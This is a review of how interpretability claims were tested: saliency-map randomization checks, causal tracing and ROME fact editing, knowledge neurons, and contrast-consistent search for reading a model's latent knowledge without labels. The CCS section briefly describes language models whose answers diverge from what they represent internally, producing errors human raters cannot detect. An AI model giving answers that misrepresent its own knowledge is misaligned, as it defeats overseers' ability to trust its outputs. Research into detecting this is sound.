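In November 2017 Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input, adjusted the model so that its predictions stayed the same, and found that the maps from many methods changed. For example, gradient times input gives (3, −1) for the function 3x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1). Adding 10 to both input values and subtracting 20 from the output to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, but gradient times input becomes (33, −11). The plain gradient stays at (3, −1).

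Nie, Zhang and Patel's *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (May 2018) came closest to the later result. They argued, with theory and experiments, that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decisions.

A first version of the randomization test was public by June 2018. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks, even when the method is integrated gradients. Two of that method's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied that month in *A Note about*, and traced the result to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had ignored whether a pixel counted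 for or against the class, and it had included black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives those pixels exactly zero for any network, so the maps from the trained and random networks automatically agreed on most pixels.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Two random maps multiplied by the same digit correlate at 0.424, so the remaining correlation comes from the image itself. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero. They said this experiment did not show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, but that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy either.

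### The tests of October 2018

The full paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), took these objections into account. It compared maps with and without signs and reached different conclusions about different methods. Been Kim, a co-author, had also worked on SmoothGrad and on the paper by Kindermans and colleagues.

The model parameter randomization test compares the map from a trained network with the map from the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. A fully randomized network has learned nothing about dogs or digits, so it serves as a null model, a system known to lack what is being looked for. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and randomized one more layer at a time until they reached the input. In the layer-by-layer version,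 they randomized a single layer and left the others trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

In the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of these labels. The network could only do this by memorising the training images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

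They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs trained on the ImageNet collection, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. Four measures of similarity supplemented the eye:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which asks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.
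- The same correlation with signs kept.
- SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the direction of edges in each part of the map.

A two-input function shows why the signs matter. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with trained weights 3 and −1, and an input of (10, 1). Randomization replaces the weights with, say, −0.5 and 2.

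| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −1 | −0.5, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 30, −1 | −5, 2 |

By the gradient, x₁ matters most in the trained function and x₂ in the random one, so the explanation has changed and the method passes. SmoothGrad gives the same numbers as the gradient, because the gradient here is the same for every input. Gradient times input puts x₁ first both times if one ignores signs, simply because x₁ is large. With signs, x₁ goes from strongly for to against. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero matches gradient times input exactly. (The paper prints half these values for integrated gradients, through a slip in the integral.)

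Inception v3 showed the same pattern. The gradient map changed as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that it and Grad-CAM passed the test. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. But the outline of a bird remained visible after many more steps, and the unsigned correlation, SSIM and HOG also stayed high. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change at all, no matter how much of the network was random.

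Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests less clearly than its reputation suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were high and clustered with those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because any two blurry maps have similar local patterns.

The test with shuffled labels led to similar conclusions. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but they still marked most of the digit as favourable evidence, even though the network could not recognise digits. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's age from skeletal X-rays. The trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network.

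### Why guided backpropagation finds edges

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no classifier and no training, and its output strongly resembles a guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why in the simplest case, a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is

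∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where a is 1 for a nearby unit that was active and 0 for one that was not. On a blank wall, all units do the same thing and every pixel gets the same value. At the border between wall and door the pattern of active units changes, so the border stands out, whatever numbers the filter contains.

That derivation also applies to the plain gradient, but the plain gradient passed. The difference comes from the layers above. Suppose a patch of two pixels is dark on the left and bright on the right, x = (−1, 1), and three filters look at it: (−2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Their dot products with the patch are 3, 1 and 2, so all three units are active. Backpropagation multiplies each filter by the signal r that arrives from above and adds the results.

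| | Signals from above | Plain gradient on the patch | Guided backpropagation on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained upper layers | 2, 1, −1 | −2, 3 | −3, 4 |
| Random upper layers | −1, −2, 1 | −1, −4 | −1, 1 |

The random layers wreck the plain gradient's picture of the patch. Guided backpropagation shows dark on the left and bright on the right both times. This is no accident of the numbers. If m is the map on the patch, then

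m·x = Σₖ rₖ (wₖ·x)

In a layer without added constants, a unit is active only if wₖ·x is positive, and guided backpropagation lets through only positive r. The sum therefore cannot be negative, and the map resembles the patch for any weights, trained or random. This fits Nie and colleagues' description of the method as partial image recovery. The algebra covers only how each patch looks, so the brightness of one patch relative to another could still depend on training.

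### What the critics of the tests found

Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task had confounded the original tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If the maps from a random network and a trained network both outline the digit, both may be correct, and their similarity is not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

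So they built tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, the classifier had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, the input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso on the trained network but both photographs on a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

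This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't vindicate the maps people had been looking at, because on an ordinary photograph of one bird the method still draws the bird whether or not the model has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld also relied largely on example maps, the kind of evidence the 2018 paper had warned about. They accepted that paper's basic principle that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores the model, but they worried that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

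Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that results depended more on the network than on the method. On 15 randomly chosen detections, guided backpropagation did well with the EfficientDet-D0 detector and badly with the older Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for the guided rule to act on, so the method reduces to the plain gradient.

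Other critics objected to how the tests were scored. In 2022 Binder and others showed that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high under top-down randomization, because the scale of the activations and some structure from the input survive it, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026). A method may therefore look worse than it is. Hedström and others (2024) proposed averaging the test over noisy copies of each input to make the result more stable, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

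There is also a theoretical limit that better scoring would not remove. In 2022, Bilodeau and others proved that, for reasonably flexible kinds of model, a method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves near a given input. Linear means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists both properties among the widely accepted requirements for a good method, and integrated gradients has both.

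The one-pixel score from earlier climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat at x = 2. Imagine a second score that climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, since both scores start at 0 and end at 1. But dimming the pixel slightly from x = 2 leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second, and the attribution can't be used to tell which will happen.

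The 2018 result still shows that a saliency map can look convincing when it hardly depends on what the network learned, and that guided backpropagation produces such maps on standard image tasks. Adebayo and colleagues never claimed that saliency maps don't work. Passing their tests does not show that a method is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the current understanding, that these checks are necessary but not sufficient.

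### From the first map to the tests

The claim that failed most clearly was a year younger than the first saliency map, so both starting points belong in the count.

| Event | Date | Months after the gradient map (December 2013) | Months after guided backpropagation (December 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human study by Selvaraju and colleagues | October 2016 | 34 | 22 |
| Input-shift test by Kindermans and colleagues | November 2017 | 47 | 35 |
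| Image-recovery argument by Nie and colleagues | May 2018 | 53 | 41 |
| Workshop version of the randomization test, and the reply to it | By June 2018 | 54 | 42 |
| Full randomization tests by Adebayo and colleagues | October 2018 | 58 | 46 |
| Modified test by Yona and Greenfeld | October 2021 | 94 | 82 |

Guided backpropagation was first tested with data after 22 months if the human study counts, or after 46 months if only the full randomization tests do. The longer figure is better for the claim about faithfulness, because the workers in the human study judged only whether a map pointed to the right object. For integrated gradients, the lag was much shorter, about 15 months from first publication to the workshop paper's criticism and the reply by the method's inventors.

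### The tests and the maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely run the randomization test on new methods, and others have applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. *Unifying VXAI* lists it as a standard measure of fidelity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so it compared the trained network's maps for 100 ImageNet images with those from a fully random network. The correlation was 0.278, and the regions selected by the two networks hardly overlapped. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied the test to integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting model, using five random versions of the network. It also compared each map with the input, which addresses the old problem of the input's own structure appearing in the explanation.

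A poor result on a randomization test does not necessarily discredit a method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods it studied, barely changed when the last three fully connected layers of a classifier were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cited the known shortcomings of top-down randomization and treated the test as one diagnostic among several. That may be reasonable, but it also means that critics can no longer settle much by showing that a method fails the test.

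*LAYER* (2025), a medical imaging paper, uses saliency scores to find which layers of tissue are associated with a kind of low back pain. The paper reports that the average score fell significantly when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, and takes this as confirmation that the scores rely on learned weights. The fall is weak evidence, because every score could shrink without changing the ranking of the tissue layers. Sundararajan and Taly had noted in 2018 that the total of integrated gradients shrinks towards zero under randomization because the network's score for the class drops.

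*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested explanations on retinal scans, shows that the choice of measure can change whether a map appears to pass. After randomization, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure. But the top-ranked tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. The paper also includes a smooth example map for a wrong prediction, with a warning that the figure is "not proof of medical correctness".

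## Causal tracing and the choice of where to edit a fact, 2022 to 2023 and after

Unlike a saliency map, causal tracing overwrites activations inside a running model and measures how the output changes. In 2022 researchers used it to find where a language model holds a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and then successfully edited the model there. Within a year another group showed that edits also succeeded at layers where tracing had found almost nothing, so the original edits' success was weak evidence that tracing had picked the right place.

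### How to trace a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, introduced the method in February 2022. They studied two transformers, GPT-2 XL with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. Each layer of such a model updates a list of numbers, h, for every token (a word or piece of a word):

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The attention output, a, brings in information from earlier tokens. The output of the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), m, is computed only from the current token's numbers.

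Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
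3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the activation at one token t and one layer ℓ with its stored clean value, v. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the probability that the restoration wins back:

effect(t, ℓ) = p(Seattle | noised subject, v restored at t and ℓ) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

If one restoration raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability that the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the effects.

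Meng and colleagues found two strong regions in these maps. One was just before the answer, as expected, and the other was in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le", since the model splits "Needle" in two). They took this second region to be where the model looks up the fact, and further experiments suggested that the MLPs there do the lookup. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time.

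They then averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one activation at the last subject token raised it to 15.0% when they used the single best layer for all facts, around layer 15, and to 19.5% when they chose the best layer for each fact. The gap is partly an artefact, because choosing the highest of several noisy numbers always raises an average, but it is also an early sign that the effect peaks at different layers for different facts.

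### Writing a new fact into one layer

If a middle MLP stores the fact, editing that MLP should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this idea. ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The subject produces a key k, and the matrix returns a value v = Wk that encodes what the model recalls about the subject.

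To insert a new fact, ROME first finds the subject's key k\* by averaging over short texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally it computes a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise disturbs the stored values V of the other keys K as little as possible:

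minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower has (0, 1), C and W are both the identity matrix, and the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean Seattle and Paris. Changing the Space Needle's value to Paris gives Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it returns (0, 1), Paris, for both landmarks, so the Eiffel Tower's value is unchanged. But the output for a third landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would shift by 0.6Λ, so an edit can also affect subjects with similar keys.

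Meng and colleagues measured such spillover with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for testing edits. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 74.1% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. After they edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model generated text that put the tower across from the Vatican.

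ROME edits one layer, chosen using averaged causal tracing results. For GPT-2 XL, the February version of the paper used layer 15 and a later version used layer 18. Both versions describe their choice as the centre of the MLPs' causal effect. For GPT-J, the layer was 6. In October 2022, the same group's MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers, also relied on tracing to choose those layers.

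The February paper already contained evidence that the best layer to edit depended on the editing method, which causal tracing does not take into account. As a comparison with ROME, Meng and colleagues edited facts by ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. They searched for the best layer using a sample of 50 facts and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both far from the layers they had chosen for ROME.

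### The test of January 2023

Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts, for each separate fact, where an edit will work. One of the four authors was Been Kim, who had also worked on the randomization tests for saliency maps. They started with a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

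(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with strong effects at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. They were very slightly harder, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to compare how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance (R²), the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and both together accounted for 94.8%.

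ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 0.947 probably reflects mostly the failure at that one layer. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. Success on paraphrases varied more, and there the choice of layer accounted for 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. This is more than 0.1, but tracing is still a poor guide to where to edit. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

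Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing results with edit success, but they had averaged both over many facts. An invented example with three facts and three layers shows how comparing averages can mislead.

| | Tracing, early layer | Tracing, middle layer | Tracing, late layer | Edit score, early layer | Edit score, middle layer | Edit score, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
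| Fact B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fact C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The average tracing effect and the average edit score both peak in the middle layer, but within each layer, the facts with the strongest tracing effects have the lowest edit scores. Editing each fact where its tracing effect is strongest (A early, B in the middle and C late) would give an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.90 for editing every fact in the middle layer.

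### Four other kinds of edit

Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for causal tracing to predict, so Hase and colleagues tested four other tasks, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain in R² from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original test) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.002 |
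| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer from the corrupted run likely | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing and causal tracing both involve recovering the right answer from the same noised input. Fact Forcing was the only editing problem with a clear link to the tracing results, and only when the edit was done by fine-tuning. When five layers were fine-tuned, adding the tracing results to the choice of layer raised R² from 0.634 to 0.666, while the gain with ROME was 0.003. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces. The erasure result matters more in practice, because nobody needs to edit a model to cope with noised names, but knowing where a fact is stored ought to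 help anyone who wants to delete it.

### What the test revised

Hase and colleagues narrowed the earlier claim. They didn't dispute the tracing measurements, and they confirmed that ROME rewrites facts very well, but they found that the layer where tracing finds a fact isn't reliably the best layer at which to change it. They concluded that tracing shows where the model's representations carry a fact, but doesn't identify the best place to intervene.

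They also offered a tentative explanation for ROME's success at layers that causal tracing had not identified. They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject builds up gradually over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer may override what the others contribute.

Meng and colleagues had similarly proposed in February 2022 that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a fact's own tracing peak gives no reason to prefer one middle layer to another. The strict claim that Hase and colleagues refuted was therefore closer to an assumption in how people used tracing than to anything the first paper had set out to prove. Both groups cite the same 2021 study of reordering a transformer's layers. Meng and colleagues took it to show that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues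 took it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they found their own explanation surprising.

Tracing remained useful for choosing which token to edit. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, which tracing had identified, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues noted that this comparison, too, relies on averages and that testing individual facts would give stronger evidence.

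### How much the traces depend on the method

Later researchers questioned the measurements. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (September 2023), Zhang and Nanda varied three choices that Meng and colleagues had made.

They first changed how the prompts were corrupted, replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. They used 145 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but replacement gave hardly any. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

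The second choice was to restore several layers at once. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers in a window may have an effect together that none has alone, so researchers should not credit a peak to the layer at its centre.

Finally, they changed the measure from the probability of the right answer to the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. With noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. So even the special role of the last subject token, which Hase and colleagues had not challenged, depends partly on the measure.

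Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. They have some evidence that this matters from a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After noise, they attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and restoring the parts that normally guide them did not fully repair this. But Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

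### Knowledge neurons

The idea that MLPs store facts is older than causal tracing. In April 2021, Dai and others proposed that a handful of individual MLP units, which they called "knowledge neurons", hold a given fact, and that suppressing or amplifying them changes how strongly the model expresses it. The first bad result came ten months later, when Meng and colleagues compared the method with others. After edits with this method, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 28.7% of prompts, hardly more than the 22.2% without editing.

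In May 2024, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that", as localized as any fact. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which can grammatically go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

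Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. Niu and colleagues counted the Italy result as a failure, though Rome could be the capital of both countries in the edited world. The synonym result is stronger evidence against ROME. These findings don't change ROME's high scores on direct prompts, but they seem to weaken the claim that it edits a model's stored knowledge and not just its outputs.

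Niu and colleagues agreed with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but rejected their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to change it. They thought researchers had looked at too little of the mechanism by concentrating on MLPs.

### Whether an edit confirms a location

Many studies find a location, edit it, and count the changed behaviour as confirmation that they found the right place. Hase and colleagues warned in 2023 that a successful edit might not be evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), using a method for finding the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, optimal edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit therefore provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

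Some kinds of localization may still be useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that removing or editing knowledge is more robust when researchers choose components by the mechanism those components carry out. This fits Niu and colleagues' optimism and is compatible with the 2023 result, which concerned causal tracing and one related method of zeroing activations.

### Tracing and editing in 2026

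Two studies from 2026 support the revision. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 with the wording "is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings for the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only examples, but if the layer changes with the wording, it is hard to choose a single layer to edit.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with test edits at each group of layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working at later layers after the tracing effects had faded. Two other localization methods agreed with tracing on both models, so a fault in the tracing method is unlikely to explain the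 mismatch in Dream. The study used the test edits to choose which layers to edit.

Other papers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) averaged traces for each of six models and edited the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules instead of single facts. Effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and verbal descriptions than for worked instances, and the study used this to decide which groups of layers to edit. Averaging may find a generally good range of layers even if it cannot find the best layer for one fact, so this practice does not directly contradict the 2023 result.

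*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing Gemma 3 at layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.01 on the harder of its two generalization measures, compared with 70.90 for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the score to 76.25. But the last layers are a weak baseline, because ROME did badly when it edited the last layers of GPT-J. A fixed block of middle layers would have been a better test of whether the tracing was worth doing.

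### From the tracing paper to its tests

Causal tracing and its use for choosing an editing layer appeared in the same paper, so the count has only one sensible starting point.

| Event | Date | Months after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test on individual facts, by Hase and colleagues | January 2023 | 11 |
| Test of patching choices, by Zhang and Nanda | September 2023 | 19 |
| Synonym and symmetry tests of ROME, by Niu and colleagues | May 2024 | 27 |
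| Test of edits as evidence for a location, by Wang and Veitch | February 2025 | 36 |

For knowledge neurons, the poor editing result came after 10 months and the grammar test after 37 months. The change in practice has no clear date, since in 2026 some researchers test layers directly while others still choose them by tracing. Kevin Meng and David Bau, two of the original authors, heard of the criticism early, as Hase and colleagues thank them for discussing the methods and conclusions.

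## Contrast-consistent search for latent knowledge, 2022 to 2023 and after

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a kind of probing for questions that nobody can supply the right answer to. The researcher hopes to read the answer from the model's activations, whereas causal tracing starts from a known fact, such as where the Space Needle stands. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, arguing that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can fit that structure perfectly.

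### Reading answers without labels

A language model's output can differ from what the model has learned. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. An ordinary probe could avoid relying on the output, but it is trained on labelled examples, so somebody must already know the answers. Burns and colleagues wanted to find a model's "latent knowledge", the information about truth in its activations, without using labels.

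CCS starts by answering every yes-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a contrast pair, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ in two obvious ways: one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Normalization is supposed to remove the first difference:

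φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over all statements that end in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average over those that end in "No". If some activation is 5 after every "Yes" and 1 after every "No", subtracting these averages makes it 0 everywhere. The subtraction doesn't remove information about whether a statement is true, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others.

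A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a probability p that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when the probe assigns a probability of 0 to one of the two statements. If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Both terms are necessary because a probe could satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for every statement and the second by outputting 0 for every statement.

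The final score is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 in the cat example, so the answer is "Yes". But the loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to choose it without labels.

### The results of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly and shifts the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. They used a supervised probe as a ceiling.

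| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The means leave out the sixth model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, direct prompting scored 90.5% and CCS 77.6%. T5 accounted for more than half of the average gain of four points, and without it the gain is slightly under two. CCS scores also varied about half as much as prompting scores when the wording of the question changed.

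A second experiment tested the method's purpose more directly. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate them and give wrong answers even where it "knew" better. Most of the models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote in the paper weakens the evidence this seems to give that CCS recovers what a model knows even when its answers are wrong. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. The robustness of CCS also depended on which activations it used. With those from UnifiedQA's decoder, the later half of the model, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

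The third row of the table, principal component analysis, turned out to matter most. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and used the top component as a classifier, without a consistency or confidence loss. It scored within about a point of CCS. They reported that this often works and took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find.

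### Doubts and first tests

The first published doubt came in the same month as the paper. Burns had suggested in a forum post that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so little extra information would be needed to pick out its own beliefs. Huben replied in another post that language models are good at role-play and may represent the beliefs of a great many characters, each set about as self-consistent as the model's own. Huben also objected that the experiments measured agreement with the correct answers, which is the same as agreement with the model's knowledge only if the model knows those answers.

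In March 2023, Roger measured the accuracy of untrained linear probes with random weights in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. The original paper had not measured this. The probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets. They could beat 50% because the scoring rule swaps all of a probe's answers whenever the probe does worse than chance.

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time forcing the new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones so that it couldn't reuse their directions. After 20 rounds, accuracy had dropped only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%.

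Roger also checked the loss on questions that the probes had not seen in training. A probe that ignores its input and gives every statement the same probability p has the loss

L = (2p − 1)² + p²

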